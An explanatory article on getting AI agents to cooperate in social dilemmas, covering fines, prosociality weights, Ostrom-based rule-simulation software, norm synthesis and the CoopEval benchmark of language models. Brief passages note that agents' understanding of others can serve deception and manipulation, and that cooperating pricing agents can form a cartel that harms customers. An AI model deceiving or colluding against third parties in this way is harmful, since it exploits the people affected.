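# Cooperative and prosocial behaviour in groups of AI agents: shared rules, agents' minds, and their combination

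## Why groups of AI agents fail to cooperate, and two ways to change that

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, yet all of them do better if all cooperate. In overfishing, for example, each boat profits from a larger catch, but the fishery collapses if every boat takes one. AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it, face the same problem when they share a resource, divide up work or trade. Researchers can get such agents to cooperate in two broad ways. They can set rules for the whole group and back them with rewards or penalties, or they can change the agents themselves so that each one understands the others better or gives some weight to their welfare.

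The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma, with two players and two actions. Each player either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff but benefits the group, or defects, which is the selfish choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to make language models cooperate, uses a version in which each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other player receives 0.

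If an agent's partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the partner does, so game theorists call it the dominant action. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Even an agent that recognises the problem drops from 1 to 0 if it switches to cooperation alone.

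Social welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, is 4 under mutual cooperation, 3 when one agent defects and 2 when both do. Whenever an agent switches from defection to cooperation, its own payoff falls by 1 and its partner's rises by 2.

### A fine and a prosociality weight

Suppose an enforcer can see who defected and fine each defector f. Defecting now brings 3 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector. Cooperating is better when 2 > 3 − f and 0 > 1 − f, respectively, and both conditions reduce to f > 1. A fine above 1 therefore makes cooperation dominant even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. When both agents cooperate, neither pays the fine and welfare reaches the full 4. If the enforcer catches only half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 2, because the expected fine for defecting is then f/2.

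The other remedy changes what the agent tries to maximise and leaves the payoffs as they are. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that maximises u + λW, where u is its own payoff, W is social welfare and λ is its prosociality weight. A purely selfish agent has λ = 0. Against a cooperating partner, cooperation is worth 2 + 4λ to the agent and defection 3 + 3λ. Against a defecting partner, the values are 0 + 3λ and 1 + 2λ. In both cases, cooperation is worth more when λ > 1.

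Even with a weight λ above 1, an agent values its own payoff more than its partner's, because W includes both. For two agents, u + λW equals (1 + λ) times the agent's own payoff plus λ times the partner's, so at λ = 1 the partner's payoff counts half as much as the agent's own. Cooperation lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so it is worthwhile for an agent that counts the partner's payoff at more than half its own, which requires λ above 1. The table shows the effect of both remedies, with a fine of 1.5 and a weight of 1.5.

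| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Social welfare | Agent's payoff with the fine | Agent's u + λW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 |

The two thresholds are equal here only because of the payoffs chosen. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) gives a version with two herders on one meadow. Each gets 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if neither does. If only one limits their herd, that herder gets −1 and the other gets 11. The temptation to defect is again 1, so the fine must again exceed 1. But a lone defector now destroys 10 units of welfare to gain 1, so the same calculation gives a threshold of λ = 0.1. The fine needed depends only on the temptation,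 while the weight needed depends on the temptation divided by the damage, a ratio that Apt and Schäfer (2011) derive for games in general in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. A small weight is therefore enough when defection destroys much more welfare than the defector gains.

The threshold also depends on group size, and a larger group can lower or raise it. If every cooperator pays 1 and gives 2 to each other member, the threshold under Apt and Schäfer's formula falls from 1 with two agents to 1/17 with ten. If members instead pay into a common pot, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally, the threshold rises from 1 with three members to 1.9 with thirty. In some games, including their version of the overused commons, no finite weight makes the best outcome a Nash equilibrium.

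The fine applies to both agents, whatever their preferences, while the weight changes only the agent that has it. If an agent with λ = 1.5 is paired with a selfish one, the first still cooperates and the second still defects, so their payoffs are 0 and 3. Welfare is higher than under mutual defection, but only the selfish agent gains, and its partner is worse off than if both had defected.

### The collective and the individual approach

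*Engineering Pro-social Values in Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2022) describes two ways to get AI agents to cooperate. The "collective approach" works through norms that apply to a whole society of agents, and the "individual approach" equips each agent to reason about its peers. For the collective approach, Montes's doctoral work produced a language for writing down a community's rules. For the individual approach, it produced an agent that infers what others know from their actions. The finished thesis, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023), also gives a reason to combine the two approaches. Agents that negotiate over which norms to adopt need to judge a proposal by the other side's values as well as their own, or they will keep making proposals that nobody accepts.

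The basic unit of the collective approach is the institution, a set of shared rules, along with any monitoring and enforcement, that governs how agents interact. It need not involve a government. Ostrom describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers draw lots each September for named fishing sites. Each day every boat moves one site east, or one site west after January, so that all get a turn at the good sites. Anyone who takes a good site out of turn is likely to meet the fisher assigned to it that day, who has a strong reason to arrive early, so enforcement takes almost no resources. The rules took more than a decade of trial and error to develop, and Ostrom argues that officials could not have written them without having staff fish the area for a long time.

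A norm is a rule about what members of a group should or should not do. Montes notes that researchers on multi-agent systems use the word for both conventions, which spread through a population by imitation, and prescriptions, which are obligations, permissions and prohibitions that usually come from a central authority. A system can enforce a prescription by regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, or by sanctions, which reward or punish agents after they act. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fine is a sanction, whereas regimentation would remove the option to defect.

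Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) traces it to the economist Leonid Hurwicz and calls it "game theory run in reverse", since the designer starts from the outcome and looks for a game that leads to it. Setting f just above 1 is a very simple example. Real cases are harder, largely because agents know things that the designer does not. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, no mechanism can in general secure every worthwhile trade while leaving neither party worse off for taking part and using no outside money.

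### Understanding another agent is not caring about it

Cognitive design is everything that a developer builds into an individual agent: its goals, its reasoning about others (as in Montes's agents), its simulated emotions and its training. That training is often reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain more reward.

One is theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or intends. Better theory of mind does not always make an agent more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it makes no difference, because defection is the selfish agent's best choice whatever its partner does. In games where predicting the partner's move does help, an agent can use that prediction for good or bad ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, warns that the ability to understand other agents can improve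 cooperation but also deception and manipulation.

The other ingredient is concern for others' welfare, which a prosocial agent values for its own sake and not only as a means to its own payoff. An agent that cooperates to avoid a fine or to keep a good reputation with future partners is not prosocial, though its behaviour might look the same.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding another's state or viewpoint. Affective empathy is having one's own state change with the other's, such as becoming distressed when they are. People can have cognitive empathy with little affective empathy. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026), a paper on companion chatbots, cites Blair's 2005 review of findings that people with psychopathic traits respond weakly to others' distress but can still represent what others think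 and feel. The paper adds that these findings do not settle what a language model is doing, since a model has no emotional machinery that could be blunted.

The formula u + λW shows why an agent may need both understanding and concern. The agent uses its understanding to estimate the partner's payoff, which goes into W, and λ sets how much that estimate counts. If λ = 0, even a perfect estimate has no effect. But an agent with λ = 5 would still defect if it wrongly believed that cooperating gave its partner only 0.5, because it would expect cooperation to lower the total payoff.

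### Cooperative AI and language-model agents

Montes's work belongs to a wider research programme that became known as cooperative AI around 2020. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that their field had spent too much effort on games like chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By their rough count, 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They prepared the paper for a workshop that December, and a *Nature* commentary in May 2021 announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million in funding.

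Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish collective from individual approaches. Their "planner perspective" is about improving a population's welfare, usually through policies and institutions, while their "individual perspective" is about achieving one participant's goals, usually by making it more capable of cooperating. This distinction doesn't match Montes's exactly, because an agent can become a better negotiator without becoming kinder. Dafoe and colleagues also take agents' basic preferences as given, so a prosociality weight falls largely outside their programme.

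For a long time, these agents were mostly simple programs in simulated worlds. Now they are often language-model agents, which are large language models that observe a situation and choose actions in it. Huang and colleagues expect such agents to negotiate service agreements, trade information, allocate shared resources and maintain common codebases with little human oversight. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from one model serving one user to many systems whose goals partly conflict. Promises are a weak way to secure cooperation among such agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and terminate agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. Recent models also consistently defect in one-off dilemmas when no mechanism is in place to support cooperation.

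Researchers disagree about whether to put more effort into the rules or the agents. Huang and colleagues argue that rules alone leave a gap that only prosocial agents can close. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, a group that shares three members with Huang's, argue what sounds like the opposite, that "aligned individuals are not enough" and that someone has to design the group as well. Both can be true, and which matters more in a given case depends largely on the information and control each remedy requires. A fine requires an enforcer that can observe defection and collect payment. A prosociality weight requires access to the agents' goals or training, and agents that can tell what others stand to gain or lose.

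Rules have an advantage over prosocial dispositions when some members of a group are selfish, since rules can work on agents that don't care about others. However, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that incentive schemes erode as participants adapt to them. Huang and colleagues accept that selfish agents will exploit prosocial ones unless there is some way to certify which agents are cooperative. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that we cannot assume all agents in an open system received the same moral instruction, because they come from many providers.

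W adds up only the payoffs of the agents in the game, so raising it can harm other people. If the two agents set prices for rival shops, "cooperate" can mean keeping prices high. A fine on defection or a generous λ then makes the cartel more stable, and customers pay more.

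## Written rules for a fishing community: predicting what a group will do under them

A community deciding whether to adopt a rule needs some idea of what its members will do under it. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, turned Elinor Ostrom's theory of institutions into software to predict this. The community writes its present rules and a proposed change in a formal language, and the program works out how agents would behave under each version. The main example, a fishery with two boats, is small enough to check by hand, and the check gives a different answer from the published one.

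### Ostrom's framework

Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework lists what an analyst has to know about a social interaction, which she calls an action situation, to explain how it turns out. The physical surroundings, the attributes of the people involved and the rules they follow all shape the situation. A community can rarely change its surroundings or its members quickly, so to change the outcome it usually has to change its rules.

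An action situation has seven components, and Ostrom matches each with a type of rule. Montes and colleagues use only four types.

| Component | In the fishery | Ostrom's rule type | Type in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Alice and Bob | Boundary | Boundary |
| Positions | Fisher, announcer | Position | Position |
| Actions | Go to a spot, stay, leave | Choice | Choice |
| Control over results | Two boats that meet twice fight | Aggregation | Control |
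| Possible outcomes | Who ends up where, who won a fight | Scope | Control |
| Costs and benefits | Value of a spot, cost of a lost fight | Payoff | Control |
| Information | What each fisher knows when choosing | Information | None |

Here, "rule" means regulations and physical laws, which determine what agents can do and what happens when they do it. The term excludes precepts, such as the five precepts of Buddhism, which guide a person's choices within a situation. Precepts belong on the individual side of Montes's distinction between collective and individual approaches, and the software does not model them.

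### From written rules to a game tree

In the Action Situation Language, every rule has a type, a priority and a statement of the form "if … then … where …". The "if" part identifies whom or what the rule applies to, the "then" part gives its effect, and the "where" part lists any further conditions. One rule for a repeated prisoner's dilemma looks like this in simplified form:

`if role(P, prisoner) then ~can(P, defect) where [defected_twice_running(P)]`

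The tilde cancels a permission that a lower-priority rule grants, so a prisoner who has just defected twice in a row cannot defect a third time. Rules with priority 0 describe the existing situation, including physical facts. Possible regulations that the community could add have priority 1 or higher and override any conflicting rules with lower priority. To compare the situation with and without a regulation, the user tells the program to ignore all rules above a chosen priority. If two conflicting rules have the same priority, the result depends on the arbitrary order in which the program sorts them, so the rule writer has to avoid such conflicts.

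The ban on a third defection is a regimented norm. Montes and colleagues tested it in three rounds of a game in which mutual cooperation pays 6 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, and a lone defector gets 9 while the partner gets nothing. Without the ban, both agents defect in every round and finish with 9. With the ban, both finish with 12 in every outcome the program predicts. Full cooperation would give them 18 each. A sanction is written as a control rule instead, which can attach probabilities to effects, so that a forbidden action brings a punishment with probability P and its ordinary result with probability 1 − P.

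A game engine turns the rules into an extensive-form game, a tree in which each branching point is an agent's decision or a chance event. It applies the boundary rules to determine who takes part and the position rules to give them roles. The facts that hold at the start form the root. The choice rules determine which actions each agent has, and the engine draws a branch for every combination of the agents' actions. Agents move simultaneously within a round, so each chooses without seeing the others' choices. The control rules then determine what is true at the end of each branch, with a chance event wherever an action has an uncertain effect. The engine repeats this from each new endpoint until a stopping condition holds or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

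Once the tree is complete, the user assigns payoffs and the program solves the game backwards. It finds a Nash equilibrium of each final round, replaces that round with the equilibrium's payoffs, and moves up one level. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives a distribution over outcomes. The community also supplies a function that scores outcomes by its own values, for example 1 for a peaceful outcome and 0 for a violent one. The rules' overall score is the average over this distribution.

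The number of branches in a tree rises exponentially with the number of agents and rounds. Three rounds of a two-player dilemma can play out in 64 ways. With ten agents and two actions each, a single round has 1,024 possible results and three rounds have more than a billion. Montes and colleagues point out that separate processors can build different branches at the same time, but this does not change the exponential growth. Anyone can try the engine through AI4Europe's open-source library *ngames*.

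### Two fishers and one good spot

The fishery comes from a 1994 book by Ostrom, Gardner and Walker. Alice and Bob start on the shore, and each heads for one of two spots. Spot 1 is worth 10 and spot 2 is worth 5. If they choose different spots, both fish without a fight. If they choose the same spot, each decides whether to stay or leave for the other one, and whoever leaves loses 2. If only one leaves, they end up at different spots. If both stay or both leave, they end up at the same spot and fight. The winner gets the spot and the loser gets −6. Alice is stronger, and the published probabilities imply that she wins about 63 per cent of fights.

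The important point in the tree is the one where both boats have reached spot 1. These are the expected payoffs there, with Alice's first:

| | Bob stays | Bob leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays | 4.1, −0.1 (fight) | 10, 3 |
| Alice leaves | 3, 10 | −1.1, −3.9 (fight) |

In the published solution, Alice heads for spot 1 with probability 0.71 and Bob with probability 0.84, so they meet there about 60 per cent of the time. Bob then always stays, and Alice stays with probability 0.82, so the chance of a fight there is 0.71 × 0.84 × 0.82, or 49 per cent. Fights at spot 2 add 2 percentage points, for a total of 51 per cent.

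Montes and colleagues then add a regulation they call "first-in-time, first-in-right". If both fishers head for the same spot, they race, and the first to arrive keeps it. In the tree, the race is a chance event that replaces the four-way choice in the table. Afterwards the winner can only stay and the loser can only leave, which removes the two branches that ended in a fight. Both fishers still head for spot 1, because even Alice, who wins only 38 per cent of races, expects 5.7 from trying, compared with 5 at spot 2.

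Another regulation, "first-to-announce, first-in-right", appoints one fisher to announce a spot before anyone leaves the shore. In the published game tree, this is Bob. If he goes to the spot he announced, he is sure to win any race there. If he goes elsewhere, an ordinary race decides who gets the spot. He announces spot 1 and goes there, which gives him 10, the highest payoff in the game. Alice would get 3 by following him and then having to leave, but 5 by going straight to spot 2, so she goes to spot 2 and the fishers no longer race or fight.

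Neither amended tree contains a fight, so violence disappears whatever the fishers want or believe. The regulations assume perfect enforcement, since a fisher who loses the race cannot refuse to leave. When enforcement is left to the agents, the results from the same software can be much less encouraging. Montes and colleagues also modelled a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which a defector gains 3 and each of the others loses 1. A monitor sees the defection 60 per cent of the time and can then take 9 from the defector, losing 2 itself. If the monitor punished every defection it saw, defecting would have an expected payoff of −2.4. But the monitor gains nothing by punishing, so it never does, and the agent always defects. Adding a second monitor that can punish the first for failing to act does not change this outcome, because the second monitor would also lose by punishing.

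### Checking the prediction

The 51 per cent figure does not follow from the payoffs. In the table above, Alice does better by staying whatever Bob does. She gets 4.1 rather than 3 if he stays, and 10 rather than −1.1 if he leaves. She should therefore always stay. Bob then gets −0.1 by fighting her and 3 by leaving, so he should always leave. This means Alice gets 10 by heading for spot 1 wherever Bob goes. Bob gets 3 if he follows her there and 5 if he goes to spot 2, so they never meet. The published strategies are consistent with the payoffs everywhere else in the tree. The error probably comes from the solver, which searches numerically for strategies that leave the agents little to gain by switching and can stop before it reaches an exact equilibrium. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2023), in *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework (Extended Abstract)*,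 still put the share of violent outcomes at about half.

| Rules | Fights | Alice's expected payoff | Bob's expected payoff | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, published strategies | 51% | 4.8 | 4.2 | 9 |
| Default, exact equilibrium | 0% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First in time | 0% | 5.7 | 7.3 | 13 |
| First to announce (Bob) | 0% | 5 | 10 | 15 |

This changes the case for both regulations. Compared with the exact equilibrium, the race lowers social welfare by 2, because the loser always makes a wasted trip. The announcement does not change welfare, but it gives the good spot to the announcer instead of the stronger fisher. That might well be fairer, especially if the fishers take turns or draw lots for the role, but fairness is a different argument from preventing violence.

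A regulation can help more when the fishers are evenly matched. If each wins half of all fights, then at spot 1 each does better by leaving when the other stays and staying when the other leaves. In the peaceful equilibria, one fisher always gives way, but the default rules don't determine which one. In another equilibrium, both choose at random with the same probabilities and, by coincidence, 51 per cent of encounters again end in a fight. The prediction therefore depends on which equilibrium the solver returns, as well as on the payoffs.

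Making these fishers prosocial would reduce fighting but would not give them a way to coordinate. Suppose both cared only about social welfare, as an agent that maximises u + λW comes to do when λ becomes very large. Each would want exactly one of them to leave but would have to guess which. If both chose at random with the same probabilities, 56 per cent of their meetings at spot 1 would end in a fight, compared with 86 per cent for selfish fishers. An announcement would let them coordinate.

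The engine also assumes that the fishers know each other's strength. At these payoffs, a fisher who expects to win more than 9 fights in 16 should stay at spot 1 whatever the other does. If both fishers overrate themselves that much, they fight. The language cannot express this kind of mistake, because it has no information rules and the only thing an agent can be unaware of is another agent's simultaneous move. It also cannot express agents joining, leaving or changing roles once the game has begun.

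Ostrom thought it was a mistake to base policy on the assumption that people who share a resource are selfish maximisers without norms. The software does not require that assumption, because the tree is separate from the model of how agents decide. A user could therefore replace the Nash equilibrium with choices observed in real agents. But every published example uses the equilibrium, and none compares its predictions with what people or AI agents did.

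### Searching for rules that promote a value

The Action Situation Language evaluates rules that people have already proposed, whereas an earlier method searches for rules automatically. Montes and Sierra introduced this method in a 2021 conference paper, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, and described it in full in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). The designer writes norms with adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate, and defines a function that scores any state of the society from −1 (strongly opposed to a value) to 1 (strongly in favour). The alignment of a set of norms with the value is the expected score of the society's final state. The program estimates this by simulating the society many times under those norms and averaging the final scores.

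The example model has 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100, ranked by wealth and divided into five equal groups. At each step they pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and goes back to them. Ten are evaders who always try not to pay. Four norms set the tax rate for each group, each group's share of the fund, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half) and the fine.

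Montes and Sierra measure two values, equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1. Fairness is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group. They then search for good norms with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidate sets of norms, scores each on 500 simulated runs of ten steps, combines the better ones and repeats. The algorithm stops once a candidate's alignment passes 0.9, so the norms they call optimal for a single value are very good but not necessarily the best possible.

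For equality, the search found tax rates between 20 and 35 per cent and fairly even shares of the fund, with an alignment of 0.95. For fairness, it reached 0.93, although the fine was lower than in the equality set, at 56 per cent against 61. This alignment came mostly from taxing the richer groups at up to 72 per cent, since uncaught evaders tend to rise into them, and returning much of the money to the middle, where there are few evaders. The poorest group paid 1 per cent in tax and received 2 per cent of the fund, so an evader who fell into it stayed there.

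To find out which norms matter, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of teamwork. A norm's Shapley value is how much alignment rises when that norm is introduced, averaged over all 24 orders in which the four norms could be introduced one at a time. The four values always add up to the total improvement over a baseline in which nothing changes.

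| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Chance of catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Total | 0.61 | 1.52 |

Montes and Sierra conclude from the equality column that collecting taxes narrows the wealth distribution and that redistribution contributes almost nothing, but the choice of baseline explains the result better. A tax that takes the same percentage from everybody leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the rates here are not far from uniform. Inequality falls because the money is handed back in equal amounts. A Shapley value measures a norm's contribution relative to whatever setting the designer has chosen to represent its absence. For the redistribution norm, that setting is already equal shares, so "removing" the norm leaves equal redistribution in place, and its effect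 is attributed to the tax.

The two values also conflict. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under some norms if the alignment with each value is at least d, so the lowest alignment determines the degree.

| Norms selected for | Equality | Fairness | Degree of compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
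| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Equality × fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Highest degree of compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Under the equality norms, most evaders become the richest members of society, while everyone else has nearly equal wealth. The fairness norms do better on equality than the equality norms do on fairness, but partly because they impoverish many honest agents along with the evaders. Searching directly for the highest compatibility raises the weaker value only from 0.71 to 0.74 and lowers fairness by 0.14. The method provides no way to judge whether that gain justifies the loss.

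The agents in this model never change their behaviour in response to the rules. An evader keeps evading however large the fine, so the norms can redistribute money but cannot deter anyone. The later language lets agents respond to the rules, but it has no automatic search for norms. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) extended the search by using evolutionary algorithms to optimise norms for several values at once in a population of differing agents.

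All of these methods require someone to turn a value into a formula, and Montes and Sierra deliberately leave that to the system's designer. Their measure of fairness depends only on where the evaders end up. A designer who thought fairness also meant protecting honest agents from losses would score the same norms quite differently, and the search would return other norms.

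## Repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts compared on the same language models

The software described in the last section predicts what rational agents would do under a set of rules, but it cannot show whether real agents will find the cooperative outcome when one exists. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with CoopEval, the benchmark that supplied the opening prisoner's dilemma. They ran the same six language models through the same four games and changed only the mechanism: repeated play, reputation, a mediator or a payment contract. All four mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation, but the models achieved between 23 and 80 per cent of the possible gain.

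### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

Each mechanism changes the game so that a selfish agent can do better by cooperating, without changing the agents' goals. Ordinary conversation does not change the game in this way, because the payoff from defecting is still 1 higher than the payoff from cooperating, whatever the agents promise each other.

When the same two agents play repeatedly, each can respond to the other's past behaviour, which researchers call direct reciprocity. A simple strategy is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. If both agents use this strategy, each gets 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects from the start gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2.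 CoopEval uses δ = 0.8, which gives expected totals of 10 for cooperating and 7 for defecting. The end has to be uncertain because if both agents knew which round was the last, they would defect in it, which would leave no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Under reputation, an agent meets a new partner each round and sees that partner's record. It has a reason to cooperate if future partners will treat it better for doing so, which is called indirect reciprocity. But an agent that punished a cheat and the cheat itself both have defections on their records. A norm called "standing" distinguishes them. Every agent starts out good and becomes bad only by defecting against a good partner, and everyone cooperates with good agents and defects against bad ones. To apply the norm, an agent must know whom its partner defected against and what that former partner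 had done before. CoopEval has a simpler version of reputation, which shows only the partner's own recent rounds, and a fuller one, which also traces the histories of the partner's former partners and of their partners.

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. These are the payoffs, with the agent's first:

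| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Agent cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives an agent a lower payoff than the alternatives, and it gives 1 more than defecting if the partner also delegates. The mediator must defect for an agent that delegates alone, because if it cooperated, the partner could defect and get 3.

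A contract sets payments between the agents based on their actions, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a defector must pay its partner p. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 3 − p and cooperating earns 2. If the partner defects, cooperating earns p and defecting still earns 1, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is better in both cases when p > 1. The fine in the opening section had the same threshold, but here the other agent receives the money, so the payment doesn't reduce their combined payoff.

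Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game with an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria. Agents can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts and, if another round is likely enough, under repetition or under reputation with full records. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which carrying out each threat would be an agent's best choice if the occasion arose. For simpler records, or histories that go back only a fixed number of rounds, the proof gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

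The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to cooperate, delegate or sign.

### Six models in four games

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, CoopEval uses three other social dilemmas:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or pay it into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. Each gets 1.5 if all pay and 1 if nobody does.
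- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller receives that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does.

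The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own total points and used neutral labels for the actions. They ran every combination of models three times in each game, except under reputation, where partners changed at random each round, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In repeated games, the agents saw the previous three rounds. The researchers ran 15 rounds and weighted each by the probability that play would have reached it, instead of ending play at random.

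Three rounds of memory are enough to deter a selfish agent from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent gains 1 by defecting, but then loses 1 in each of at least three later rounds. At δ = 0.8, three such losses are worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, more than the gain of 1.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The last column shows the score after models with higher payoffs have spread through the population.

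| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simpler records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
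| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the five recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time, though much less in the public goods game. When the models cooperated under a mechanism, the reasons they wrote down were mostly their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do, so they were not prosocial in the sense used here.

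The ranking of the mechanisms depends on the game. Much of the lead for contracts comes from the public goods game, while repetition did best in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the difficulty is trusting the other player to choose it. The order almost reversed in that game, with simpler reputation records doing best, at an average payoff of 4.96 out of 5, and contracts doing worst, at 4.33.

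### Why more reputation information did worse

The fuller records contain the information needed to apply the standing norm, yet they scored lower than the simpler ones. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra detail did more harm than good, and compare this with evidence that people tend to judge reputations by simple rules. They also suggest that mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can turn them into a decision. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas an agent given a record has to work out a partner's next move from its past. The agents also had no way to agree on a norm for judging that past.

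The models' behaviour fits this explanation. Under reputation, 58 per cent of their decisions involved uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, and reciprocity was not among their reasons. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A good record therefore brought no reward, so the models had no reason to build one.

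The evidence that fuller records are worse is weaker than the averages suggest. More than half of the gap comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also varied the length of the history and the chance of another round, and fuller records did better in two of the five settings. At δ = 0.8, both versions scored highest with the shortest history (two rounds). Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly, and cite *The Memory Curse* (2026), a paper on how longer recall reduces cooperation among language-model agents.

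In the same tests, the score with simpler records fell as the game became more likely to continue, from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at δ = 0.8 and 0.32 at δ = 0.9. This result is more troubling for reputation, because a good reputation should be worth more when the game is likely to continue, so cooperation should have risen. The models do not seem to have been responding to the incentive that supports the equilibrium.

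### Proposing and voting on mediators and contracts

The agents in CoopEval design their own mediators and contracts. Each agent proposes one, and then every agent marks all the proposals it approves of. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks any tie. The agents then decide whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

With this procedure, one good proposal is often enough for the whole group, and most proposals were good. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, universal delegation was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write, with success rates of 83 per cent for Claude and 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

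Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. This is especially harmful with three players. If a mediator contributes to the pot only when all three delegate, a single refusal ends cooperation for everyone.

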